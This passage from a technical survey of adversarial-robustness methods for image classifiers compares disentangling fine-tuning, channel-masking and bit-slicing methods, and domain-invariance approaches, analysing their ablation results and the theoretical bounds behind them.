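2. Update D₂, and nothing else, to reduce L₁.
3. Hold f₂ fixed and update the rest of the network to reduce L₂.
4. Update the rest of the network again to reduce L₃.

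L₁ trains only D₂, because otherwise the whole network would learn to make the wrong class easier to predict. D₂ can only extract what the shared representation already contains, and L₂ then trains the rest of the network to move f₁ away from what D₂ extracts. In AAT, however, the wrong labels train a whole encoder, because the aim is to make the non-robust part as informative as possible.

The two methods also use different wrong labels. AAT uses the class that a successful attack produced, while disentangling fine-tuning uses the most likely incorrect class, which exists even when the attack fails and the network still predicts the true class. Attacks often fail. On CIFAR-10, the finished ResNet-18 (a smaller architecture) classified 52.70% of test images correctly under 20-step PGD. For those images, y′ is only the second most likely class, and the evidence for it may have been in the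 image before the attack, as when a truck already looks somewhat like a car.

L₂ is also limited, because minimizing it does not guarantee that f₁ and f₂ contain different information. The loss is lowest when the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, but each is then a multiple of the other, so they contain the same information. L₁ and L₃ rule out the simplest case of this kind by assigning the vectors different labels, but they do not ensure that the contents are separate. On clean images, f₂ still predicts the true class far better than guessing.

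### Why the finished network has no separate parts

At test time, the method needs only the scores that come from f₁:

W f₁ = W ( D₁ h(x) ) = ( W D₁ ) h(x)

No nonlinear step separates D₁ from the classifier W, so their product W D₁ is a single matrix that can replace W. In the ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues used, h(x) has 512 values and D₁ is a 512 × 512 matrix, so W D₁ is the same size as W. The scores don't depend on D₂, so it can be deleted.

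The finished network has the same architecture as before and takes no longer to run. During training, the two blocks add about 0.5 million weights to the ResNet-18's 11.2 million. The whole process, including the initial standard training, took 1,510 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,330 for plain adversarial fine-tuning and 4,440 for adversarial training from scratch.

The merger also shows that a network with D₁ can compute only what the same network could compute with a different final classifier. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from the extra losses leading training to better weights. Unlike AAT, the method doesn't produce two representations that a user could inspect or choose between afterwards.

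### What each component contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested the components on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18. They compared plain adversarial fine-tuning with versions that add only the two blocks, only the alignment with the original network's clean representation, or both.

| Version | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 83.93% | 51.40% | 45.48% |
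| With the two blocks | 84.63% | 52.68% | 46.88% |
| With alignment | 84.61% | 51.71% | 46.81% |
| With both | 84.88% | 52.70% | 47.40% |

Each component improves all three figures when added alone, but their contributions overlap. Under AutoAttack, the blocks add 1.40 points and alignment adds 1.33, but together they add only 1.92. Adding alignment to the blocks raises accuracy under PGD by just 0.02 points. Zhou and colleagues ran each fine-tuning experiment three times and report a deviation of 0.43%, so several of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the full method's gain over plain fine-tuning is large enough to be credible.

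The ablation does not isolate the effect of the wrong labels, because adding the blocks introduces the wrong-label loss, the push away from f₂ and an extra linear layer all at once. Training f₂ on random labels instead would show whether it matters what f₁ moves away from. If that version did equally well, the benefit would come from a general regularising effect rather than from removing confused features.

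The evidence for the original explanation is also mixed. At the end of fine-tuning, the largest difference in any value between the clean and adversarial representations was 0.212 for the new method, 0.236 for plain fine-tuning and 0.453 for ARREST. Yet plain fine-tuning and ARREST had almost the same accuracy under PGD (51.40% and 51.23%), although ARREST's gap was nearly twice as large. Between epochs 2 and 14, plain fine-tuning had a smaller gap than the new method but was less robust. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that plain fine-tuning had not yet converged, so attacks could succeed with only a small change to the representation. That may be right, but it means a small gap is not in itself a sign of robustness.

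### Intrinsic features are not the same as robust features

The two methods also divide the representation differently. AAT uses the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, but Zhou and colleagues say theirs differ. Their intrinsic features are whatever a network extracts from a clean image, and their confused features arise from the attack.

Under these definitions, a useful non-robust feature of a clean image counts as intrinsic. The alignment term reflects this by training the new network to reproduce a standard network's representation of the clean image, even when the new network's input is under attack. The standard network relies heavily on non-robust features, and reproducing those that an attack can easily reverse may be impossible. When Zhou and colleagues increased the alignment weight γ, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell, as one would expect if the target contained both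 robust and non-robust features. These changes stayed below 0.60 points across the weights they tried.

The different purposes lead to different losses of accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues removed the disturbed features from a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.53% to 88.08%, but the resulting single network was robust on its own, with 56.12% accuracy under 20-step PGD. AAT++ has 94.1% clean accuracy with both parts and 39.9% robust accuracy with the robust part. Even with a perfect rule for switching between the parts, it would be about 16 points less robust than the network of Zhou and colleagues, though 6 points more accurate on clean images. A fair comparison would need the same training settings and attacks.

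### When the wrong label is a poor guide

Both methods assume that the wrong label indicates which features the attack used. This assumption fails for adversarial bugs, which Crawford and colleagues measured. These bugs are blind spots of a single network, so the wrong label carries no general information about the wrong class.

The problem is probably small for AAT and larger for disentangling fine-tuning. At the usual budget, very few successful attacks on a standard network come from blind spots, and the combined classifier in AAT is about as vulnerable as a standard network. The share is much larger in adversarially trained networks. As fine-tuning makes the network more robust, more of the wrong labels may therefore come from blind spots, leaving D₂ with less to learn about features of the data.

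*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) raises a different objection, that disentangling methods implicitly assume an attack disturbs the non-robust features completely, whereas ordinary attacks leave some of them intact. A non-robust feature that the attack missed still indicates the true class on the attacked image, so the loss treats it as robust and the robust part learns to use it. In the seven-feature example, an attack that stopped as soon as the majority vote changed could leave one of the small numbers matching the true label.

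The paper cites the persistent gap between clean and robust accuracy as evidence that attacks are incomplete. This evidence is weak, because a gap can exist even when the attack is complete, as in the seven-feature example, where the robust features alone are less accurate than all seven are on clean inputs. The objection that attacks are incomplete is still reasonable, and it suggests that the quality of the split depends on the attack used in training.

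### Unwanted features that predict the right label

Wrong labels cannot identify unreliable features that no attack within the budget reverses. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports a case in CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Prompt tuning* replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors, and adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from attacked images.

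During this training, the loss on attacked images stayed stable or fell for classes seen in training but rose for unseen classes. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to *pseudo-robust features*, which survive attacks on the training classes but do not carry over to others. Like disentangling fine-tuning, their method, ADAPT, models the unwanted features separately and pushes the useful part away from them. It trains a set of *decoy prompts* to learn the pseudo-robust features and a *target prompt* to differ from the decoys. Only the target prompt is used at test time.

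The decoys learn to predict the true label on attacked images, because the pseudo-robust features predict it for the training classes. Training with a wrong label would instead teach the decoys the features that the attack reverses, which are not the ones ADAPT aims to remove. Since the label can't distinguish the decoys from the target, Chen and colleagues add a loss that makes the decoys' text representations dissimilar to those of ordinary handwritten phrases. They assume that those phrases capture the general meaning of each class.

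ADAPT trains the target prompt to be at right angles to the decoys by minimising the square of the cosine between them, which is lowest when the cosine is zero. This avoids the problem with opposite vectors in disentangling fine-tuning. But the loss applies only to the average of each prompt's representations over all classes, while CLIP's prediction depends mainly on how the representations of different classes differ. Two prompts could therefore have averages at right angles and still distinguish the classes in nearly the same way.

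Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two artificial features. A semantic feature separates the classes by 3 units and a shortcut feature separates them by 6, but the shortcut changes sign for the unseen classes. Standard adversarial prompt tuning relied on the shortcut and had 0% robust accuracy on the unseen classes, while the target prompt in ADAPT relied on the semantic feature. The illustration depends on the decoy using the shortcut, and a penalty favouring sparse solutions ensured that it did. The full method's loss relies on the handwritten phrases instead of this penalty, so the example shows that removing a correctly identified shortcut works, but not that the full method identifies it.

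### Repairing fragile activations

*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) repairs non-robust features instead of keeping them apart or removing them. The method uses a small network to score each activation in a layer for robustness, then splits the layer into two parts by score. An auxiliary classifier has to predict the true label from the robust activations and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust ones.

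Another network then adjusts the non-robust activations so that the auxiliary classifier can also predict the true label from them. The model adds them back to the robust ones and uses both groups for its final prediction. The method uses the wrong label only to find the activations that need adjusting. Kim and colleagues argue that deleting these activations would waste information about the class. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, their module raised a TRADES network's accuracy under 20-step PGD by 8.57 points, the largest gain they report.

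## Can the split be found by selecting channels, limiting information or slicing the input?

AAT trains a separate encoder for each kind of feature. Sorting existing values, such as a network's activations or an image's pixel values, into two groups takes less compute. This works only if each item belongs mainly to one group, so every such method assumes a particular boundary between robust and non-robust features, such as between channels, between single activations or between the bits of a pixel value.

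Each layer of a convolutional network produces a *feature map*, a stack of grids called channels. Each channel shows how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

### How much noise a channel tolerates

*Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2021) takes an adversarially trained network, keeps its weights fixed and adds random noise to the channels of the last convolutional layer. It counts a channel as robust if the channel can take a lot of noise without spoiling the prediction, and as non-robust if it can take only a little.

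The *information bottleneck* is the principle that a representation should keep information about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. For each image, the method finds the noise levels σ₁, σ₂, … (one per channel) that minimise

CE( F(Z + σ·ε), y ) + β · ½ Σₖ ( sₖ²/σₖ² + log(σₖ²/sₖ²) − 1 )

Here Z is the feature map, ε is Gaussian noise, F is the rest of the network and sₖ² is the natural variance of channel k. The first term penalises noise that makes the true label y less likely. The second is zero when the noise variance in channel k equals sₖ² and grows as it rises above or falls below that value. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

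The method then compares each σₖ² with a single threshold T, the largest natural variance of any channel. Channels with σₖ² above T form the robust part, and the others form the non-robust part.

This threshold changes what the method measures. The second term pulls σₖ² towards sₖ², which is never above T. Once the optimisation has converged, a channel can exceed T only if the first term pushes its noise upward because extra noise there makes the true label *more* likely, which is different from tolerating noise. A larger β should therefore leave fewer robust channels, as Kim, Lee and Ro observed.

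They measured the accuracy of each part of an adversarially trained VGG-16, a standard architecture, with the other channels set to zero:

| Channels used | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% | 33.98% | 16.13% |
| Robust | 99.87% | 99.38% | 83.11% | 77.59% |
| Non-robust | 34.82% | 20.64% | 7.50% | 4.69% |

The robust channels' accuracy is suspiciously high. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is more than twice that of the whole network, even on clean images. This is probably because the optimisation uses the true label of every test image, so it can select whichever channels favour that label. For attacked images, it selected channels using the clean version and its true label. These figures therefore don't describe a classifier that anyone could use, and they are weak evidence that the selected channels are robust.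 Repeating the selection with a wrong label would show how much of the result comes from the label.

The same problem affects the result for the non-robust channels. When a PGD attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, these channels alone predicted the same wrong class as the attacked network 93.43% of the time. But removing the channels that favour the true class would tend to leave evidence for the wrong class anyway.

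Kim, Lee and Ro also generated images that strongly activate each group of channels, and both groups produced recognisable pictures. For one photograph of a deer, the image from the robust channels showed a deer and the image from the non-robust channels showed a frog, which was also the network's prediction after the attack. Kim, Lee and Ro take this as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' view that people cannot understand non-robust features. However, adversarially trained networks tend to have more recognisable features, so their less robust channels may differ from the fragile features of a standard network. The method failed when Kim, Lee and Ro applied it to standard networks, where the "non-robust" channels were more accurate than the "robust" ones.

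Better evidence comes from an attack that they built on the selection, since an attacker may know the true label. It increases the influence of the non-robust channels on the loss. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 40.3% for the Carlini–Wagner attack that it extends. Targeting the robust channels instead gave 35.9%. The two groups therefore do differ in how useful they are to an attacker, though both help. (These attacks minimise the Euclidean size of the change, so the figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results at a fixed limit per pixel value.)

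### When one channel carries both kinds

Selecting whole channels can't separate robust from non-robust features if each channel mixes them. Suppose a network stores a robust feature r and a non-robust feature n in two channels, as r + n and r − n. Each channel contains both features, so deleting one removes part of both. Adding the channels gives 2r, so the features can be separated, but not by selecting channels. A method that multiplies the representation by a matrix, as disentangling fine-tuning does, could learn this sum.

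Mixed channels are probably common, because a network can store more features than it has channels (*superposition*). If two features respond to the same pattern in the image (*entanglement*), even a perfect combination of channels cannot fully separate them.

### A mask over single activations

Feature Separation and Recalibration, a repair method by Kim, Cho and colleagues, makes a weaker assumption. It scores every activation separately, so a channel can be robust at one position and non-robust at another. It still fails if robust and non-robust features share a channel at the same position, because the mask can only scale the whole activation.

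The method turns each activation's score r into a mask value between 0 and 1:

m = sigmoid( (r + g₁ − g₂) / τ )

During training, g₁ and g₂ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ is 0.1. At test time, g₁ and g₂ are equal and cancel, so a score r gives a mask value of sigmoid(10r). A score of 0.3 gives a mask value of 0.95, while a score of 0 gives 0.5, which divides the activation equally between the parts.

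With f as the feature map, the robust part is f⁺ = m·f and the non-robust part is f⁻ = (1 − m)·f. The repair network R computes a correction, so that the repaired part is f⁻ + (1 − m)·R(f⁻). Adding the robust part back gives

f⁺ + f⁻ + (1 − m)·R(f⁻) = f + (1 − m)·R(f⁻)

The module therefore keeps the whole original feature map and adds a correction, mostly where the mask is low. It never removes the non-robust activations from the final prediction.

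With h as the auxiliary classifier and y′ as the most likely wrong class, the two losses are:

- Separation: CE( h(f⁺), y ) + CE( h(f⁻), y′ )
- Recalibration: CE( h(repaired part), y )

Kim, Cho and colleagues add both to the usual adversarial training loss with a weight of 1. In a ResNet-18 they place the module after the last block, where it worked best. Placing it after the first block made the network slightly less robust than adversarial training alone did.

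### What the mask contributes

The ablations use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to compare the full module with versions that lack one component. Some of these ablations come from the *Supplementary Materials* of Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023). In the "four attacks" column, an image counts as correct only if the single-step attack, two versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack all fail on it.

| Version | Four attacks | AutoAttack |
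|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| Full module | 48.34% | 46.41% |
| No separation (correction applied everywhere) | 47.60% | 45.47% |
| No recalibration (robust part only) | 47.32% | 44.96% |
| Random mask | 46.77% | not reported |
| Binary mask (0 or 1) | 46.91% | 44.26% |

Correcting the entire feature map, without any split, gives 1.36 of the 2.30 points gained under AutoAttack. More than half of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the split, and may come from the extra layers and losses. The learned mask does identify something useful, since a random mask does worse than no mask.

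A mask that assigns each activation entirely to one part barely improves robustness under AutoAttack. Kim, Cho and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training through an abrupt cut-off. Another possible explanation is that many activations are mixtures, which a soft mask can divide between the parts.

They also tested the parts of the finished module by passing each one alone to the rest of the network. Under AutoAttack, the robust part had 45.82% accuracy, the non-robust part 28.39% and the repaired part 44.52%. The non-robust part is nearly three times as accurate as guessing, so it contains class information that survives an attack and does not meet Wang, Li and colleagues' strict definition of a non-robust representation. The repaired part is nearly as accurate as the robust part, but adding it to the robust part raises accuracy by only 0.59 points, which suggests that the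 two contain largely the same information.

Another ablation bears on whether the wrong label matters, which the experiments with disentangling fine-tuning left open. Training the non-robust part to give every class equal probability, instead of predicting the most likely wrong class, gave 47.90% accuracy under the four attacks, only 0.44 points less than the original design. It raised clean accuracy from 81.46% to 85.16%, about the same as adversarial training alone (85.02%). Most of the module's loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the wrong-label target, which adds little robustness. Kim, Cho and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the absence of malicious activations in clean images, which leaves nothing to repair. But the uniform version also separates and repairs activations, and it doesn't have this loss.

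### Suppression and its 2026 successor

Two earlier methods, Channel Activation Suppression (CAS) and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), both from 2021, used channel masks to suppress non-robust features instead of repairing them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with Feature Separation and Recalibration, with FTA2C (a 2026 refinement that aligns clean and adversarial features more closely) and with its own module, A3. All rows use adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

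| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| Feature Separation and Recalibration | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| FTA2C | 82.35% | 52.03% | 45.42% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Both suppression methods improve accuracy under PGD but reduce it under AutoAttack. Kim, Cho and colleagues found similar results in their own comparison, where CAS gained 0.12 points under AutoAttack and CIFS lost 0.17. Suppressing channels therefore seems to make PGD less effective without making the network more robust. Repairing activations does improve accuracy under AutoAttack, and the two groups measured gains of 1.64 and 2.30 points.

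A3 returns to masking channels but weakens them by different amounts. Let s₁ be the total size of all activations and s₂ the total size in the channels that a learned mask selects. The module computes

q = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies the selected channels by 1 − q and the others by q. If the total is 10,000 and the selected channels hold half of it, q is about 0.92, so the selected channels keep 8% of their strength and the others keep 92%. Because of the logarithms, this comes close to outright suppression.

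The main novelty is in training, where Gonçalves and colleagues use a version with the channels amplified as a bad example. They create it by reversing the sign of the adjustment, which gives factors of 1 + q and 1 + (1 − q). One loss requires the weakened version of an attacked image to predict the true label better than the amplified version does, and another moves the two versions' class scores apart. As with the decoy prompts in ADAPT, only the weakened version is used for predictions at test time. No loss directly trains the mask to identify non-robust channels, so the channels it selects do not necessarily meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features.

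A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table and loses only 0.67 points on clean images. But its gain over adversarial training is 9.54 points under PGD and 3.00 under AutoAttack. Although Gonçalves and colleagues designed the module to keep gradients usable, PGD evidently misses many adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. The AutoAttack gain is therefore more reliable, though an attack designed specifically for A3 might reduce it further.

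*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the repair step to data in which each object has several views. A small network corrects the adversarial features of each view, and the model adds the corrected features to the clean ones.

### Splitting by frequency or by bits

Other methods fix the split in advance. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) divides a feature map into smooth, low-frequency content and fine, high-frequency detail, assuming that attacks mainly affect the detail. It then repairs the high-frequency part and adds it back, because that part also holds useful information about the class. The entanglement experiments suggest a problem with splitting features this way, since fine texture can be a real part of the object.

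Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the image itself in *F2AT*. Each colour value has eight bits, and the highest bits account for most of the value. Their preferred setting keeps the top two bits as the *natural pattern*, which reduces every value to 0, 64, 128 or 192. The remainder, between 0 and 63, is the *perturbed pattern*.

The network still trains on whole adversarial images, with two extra losses. The first increases the estimated mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the network's features and the natural pattern, relative to that between the features and the perturbed pattern. The second raises the true class's score above the rest when the input is only the natural pattern.

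A small change to a pixel can alter its high bits, although the method assumes that it affects only the low ones. Raising a value from 60 to 68 changes its natural pattern from 0 to 64, so an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 can change the supposedly protected part by eight times that amount. With two high bits, this can happen to any value within 8 steps of a boundary, about 19% of all values. The low bits also contain much of an ordinary image's shading and texture, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

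Their argument for treating the two patterns separately also has a gap. They prove that the information in the features is approximately the sum of the information the features contain about each pattern. But the proof assumes that the features contain almost no information about the perturbed pattern, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

An ablation tests the slicing by moving all eight bits into the natural pattern, which leaves the perturbed pattern empty. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this version had 80.73% clean accuracy and 46.66% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.40% and 46.18% when the natural pattern kept only the top two bits. Slicing therefore made the network slightly less robust, with an apparent gain of 1.67 points in clean accuracy. Even that gain is doubtful, because F2AT has only 80.56% clean accuracy in the main results for the same dataset and architecture,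 which are averaged over several runs. The variation between experiments is as large as the gain. Plain adversarial training reached 42.93% under AutoAttack in the same study, so F2AT does improve robustness, but the improvement doesn't depend on splitting the image.

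## What does treating clean and adversarial images as two domains add?

Treating clean and adversarial images as two domains adds a training label that records whether an image is clean or adversarial. The methods described so far do not train a network to predict this label. It needs no extra annotation, because the training procedure generates the attacks itself. Feature desensitization and Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning use it to remove from the representation whatever reveals the domain, while DRRDN, a network described below, uses it to collect that information in a separate part of the representation.

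### A bound on the adversarial error

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a classifier on one collection of images, such as photographs, so that it works on another, such as sketches. In *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, Bashivan and colleagues apply a theorem from this field, published by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2010, to clean images and adversarial examples:

adversarial error ≤ clean error + ½ d + c

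The errors are the shares of images that a classifier gets wrong when it works from the network's representation. The *divergence* d measures how much the representations of the two domains differ. Any two classifiers from the family the network could use, such as all linear classifiers, disagree on some share of the clean images and some share of the adversarial ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, c, is the smallest sum of clean and adversarial error that a single classifier in the family can achieve.

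The proof is short. Let h be the network's classifier and h* the classifier that achieves the sum c.

1. On adversarial images, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h is therefore at most the error of h* plus their disagreement.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on adversarial images is at most ½ d larger than on clean ones.
3. On clean images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their clean errors.

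Adding these up leaves the clean error of h, ½ d and the two errors of h*, which sum to c.

Computing d directly would require a search over all pairs of classifiers, so Bashivan and colleagues estimate it with a domain discriminator. If a is the discriminator's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and adversarial representations, the estimate is

½ d ≈ 2a − 1

A discriminator that guesses gives 0, and one that is always right gives 1. If the clean error is 14% and the discriminator is right 60% of the time, the bound on the adversarial error is 34% plus c. At the same clean error, a discriminator that is right more than 93% of the time pushes the bound above 100%, which makes it useless.

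This estimate is an upper limit only if the discriminator is the best one in a family rich enough to express every pattern of disagreement between two classifiers. A poorly trained discriminator gives an estimate that is too low. Training can then reduce the estimate without making the domains more alike, by leaving the difference in a form that the discriminator does not detect.

### The three updates of feature desensitization

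Feature desensitization tries to reduce the clean error and the estimated divergence together. It uses a feature extractor F, which computes the representation, a classifier C, which is the final linear layer, and a discriminator D, whose score should be high for clean images and low for adversarial ones. For each batch, training generates an adversarial version x′ of every image x with a variant of PGD. It then makes three updates, with s(t) = log(1 + eᵗ):

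1. Update F and C to reduce CE( C(F(x)), y ), the usual classification loss on clean images.
2. Update D to reduce s( −D(F(x), y) ) + s( D(F(x′), y) ), which raises its scores for clean images and lowers them for adversarial ones.
3. Update F to reduce s( −D(F(x′), y) ), which moves the adversarial representation towards values that D scores as clean.

The last two updates form the discriminator game. Generative adversarial networks learn to produce realistic images the same way, with an image generator in place of F.

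Ordinary adversarial training only trains the classifier to label adversarial images correctly. No update does that here, so any robustness has to come from the game. Training still uses the true label y, because D receives it along with the representation and so treats each class separately.

The game adds little to training time, most of which is spent generating the attacks. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 31% longer than with adversarial training and 4% longer than with TRADES. Bashivan and colleagues also tested a version with the losses of the *Wasserstein GAN*, which use the discriminator's scores directly and still give a useful gradient when the discriminator is very accurate. This version was more robust in most of their tests.

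A simpler way to make the representations alike is to penalise the distance between F(x) and F(x′) for each image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this gave a robust accuracy of about 80%, compared with 97% for the game with the discriminator. The discriminator therefore seems to work better than direct matching, though the comparison covers only one easy dataset.

The game also makes the representation much lower-dimensional. On CIFAR-10, 12 dimensions (9 in the paper's main text) accounted for 99% of its variance, compared with 70 for a standard network and 75 for an adversarially trained one. The centres of ten classes span at most nine dimensions, so the network probably keeps little information besides the class. That may be enough for a robust classifier, but it would lack the non-robust features that AAT keeps to preserve clean accuracy.

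### Gradient reversal

In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021) train the feature extractor and discriminator against each other in a single update. They use *gradient reversal*, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced for domain adaptation in 2015. A layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −r in the backward pass.

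The discriminator comes after this layer, so it receives the ordinary gradient and learns to tell the domains apart. The feature extractor receives the reversed gradient. If raising an activation slightly would increase the discriminator's loss, ordinary training would lower that activation, but reversed training raises it. A single backward pass therefore improves the discriminator and makes its task harder. Levi and colleagues start with a small r and increase it during training.

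From the feature extractor's side, the full loss is

CE( clean image, y ) + λ · R − r · ( domain loss on clean and adversarial images )

The robustness term R is either the cross-entropy loss on the adversarial image or the penalty from TRADES. Setting r to zero therefore leaves either adversarial training that also uses clean images or TRADES itself, which isolates the effect of the discriminator. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.5 points in the cross-entropy version and 1.87 points in the TRADES version, so most of the robustness comes from the underlying training method.

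With gradient reversal, the feature extractor learns least from the images that are easiest to recognise as adversarial. Suppose the discriminator gives an adversarial image only a 1% probability of being clean. The gradient of its loss with respect to its score is then 1% of the maximum, and reversing the gradient doesn't make it larger. Feature desensitization avoids this weakness because the loss in its third update has a gradient that is 99% of the maximum for the same image.

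### The bound covers only the attack used in training

Bashivan and colleagues argue that feature desensitization has a theoretical advantage over adversarial training. Adversarial training minimises the error on PGD examples, which is only a lower bound on the true adversarial error. Feature desensitization minimises an upper bound, so they expect its robustness to carry over better to stronger and unseen attacks.

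But the upper bound applies to the distribution of adversarial examples used to compute the divergence, and those also come from PGD, so it limits only the error under PGD. A stronger attack creates a different domain, with its own divergence and its own c. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version's accuracy was 59.38% under PGD but 37.33% under AutoAttack.

Bashivan and colleagues trained a discriminator on PGD examples at one budget, used it to estimate the divergence for other attacks and budgets, and compared each estimate with the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy. The two were closely related, even for attacks not used in training. However, the comparison mixes attacks with different budgets, and a larger budget would increase both quantities under almost any theory. A stricter test would compare attacks of different strength at the same budget.

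Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, prove a bound that does cover the worst attack. They study a harder problem, in which a classifier has labelled images from one domain and must be robust on another domain without labels, such as sketches. Leaving out a term for the limited sample size, their bound is

adversarial target error ≤ source error + max over allowed changes of ( d + 2c )

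The maximum covers every way of changing the target images within the budget, and d and c refer to the changed images. If the source and target images come from the same collection, this becomes a bound for ordinary adversarial robustness. No one can compute the maximum exactly, so DART approximates it during training with five steps of PGD, and the guarantee again depends on how good the attack is. However, DART's attack is designed to increase both the divergence and the classification loss, whereas the standard attack is designed to increase only the classification loss. *TAROT* (Yang, Lee and Kim, 2025) derives another bound for the same problem, using a divergence designed for robust domain adaptation.

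### The constant is not constant

Bashivan and colleagues describe c as a constant because it does not depend on which classifier the network uses. But it does depend on the features, which the discriminator game is meant to change. A method that reduces d can therefore increase c by the same amount or more.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a single number as the input. In the source domain, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. In the target domain, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns everything between −½ and 1½ to class 1 makes no mistakes in either domain, so c = 0.

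Suppose the network now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart and the divergence falls to zero. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source domain and the lower half of the target domain. Any prediction for a given value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's errors on the two domains always sum to 1, and c rises from 0 to 1.

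An attack can have the same effect. Suppose a network has a single feature, which is +1 for clean cats and −1 for clean dogs, and half of the images show cats. The attack turns every cat's feature into −1 and every dog's into +1:

| Image | Feature when clean | Feature under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +1 | −1 |
| Dog | −1 | +1 |

In both domains, half of the values are +1 and half are −1. A discriminator given only the feature can't do better than chance, so the estimated divergence is zero. The clean error is also zero, but accuracy under attack is 0%. The bound holds only because c equals 1.

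Successful attacks have much the same effect on non-robust features. A discriminator without class labels then gives the feature extractor no training signal, because the adversarial representations already resemble clean ones.

The same objection applies to the theory behind Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning. Levi and colleagues adapt a related bound that uses a different measure of distance, and note that one of its terms does not depend on what the training algorithm produces. That is true for fixed image distributions and a fixed family of classifiers, but training for invariance changes the features, and this term depends on the features when the bound is stated in terms of them.

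### Why the class labels matter

In ordinary domain adaptation, the swapped classes are hard to detect because the target images have no labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that successful domain adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities. Swapped classes are easier to detect in adversarial training because an attacked image keeps the known label of the original. The methods use this label in two places.

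Feature desensitization gives it to the discriminator. Among images labelled "cat", a feature of +1 now means clean and −1 means adversarial, so the discriminator detects the swap immediately. This leads to a stronger bound than the one that Bashivan and colleagues cite. Let p(y) be the share of images in class y, and a(y) the accuracy of the best possible discriminator within that class. Then, for the attack in question,

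adversarial error ≤ clean error + Σ p(y) · ( 2a(y) − 1 )

with the sum running over all classes. There is no constant c. If clean and adversarial images have the same distribution of features within every class, any classifier makes the same share of errors on both. In the cat-and-dog example, a(y) is 1 for both classes, so the bound correctly allows an adversarial error of 100%.

The labels also improved robust accuracy in experiments on MNIST. At a perturbation budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1, robust accuracy with a three-layer discriminator was 90.73% without the label and 97.03% with it. With a one-layer discriminator and the label, it was only 85.96%, so the discriminator's capacity matters at least as much.

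The other option is to use the labels in a classification loss on the adversarial images, as the cross-entropy version of Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning does. Its discriminator isn't given class labels, but swapping cats and dogs would make the classification loss very large. The TRADES version also protects against this swap, because it penalises different predictions for the clean and adversarial versions of an image.

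DART combines a domain term with a classification loss on attacked target images. Because the target images have no labels, it uses labels predicted by another network. Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 2/255:

| Version | House numbers → handwritten digits | Synthetic digits → MNIST-M | Photographs → sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
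| Full method | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain term | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Without the classification loss on the target | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |

Removing the classification loss lowered performance by 13.2 to 18.9 points, which fits the argument that matching the domains is not enough. Removing the domain term lowered it by 3.4 to 21.7 points, but these figures probably overstate the term's value for ordinary adversarial training, because the two collections of images used here differ even without an attack, and the term has to reduce that difference too.

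Zhao and colleagues prove a further limit on invariant features, which applies when class frequencies differ between the two domains. If cats make up a much larger share of one domain than the other, a classifier using features with the same distribution in both must make some errors. Attacking an image doesn't change its true class, so the class frequencies stay the same and this limit doesn't apply to adversarial examples.

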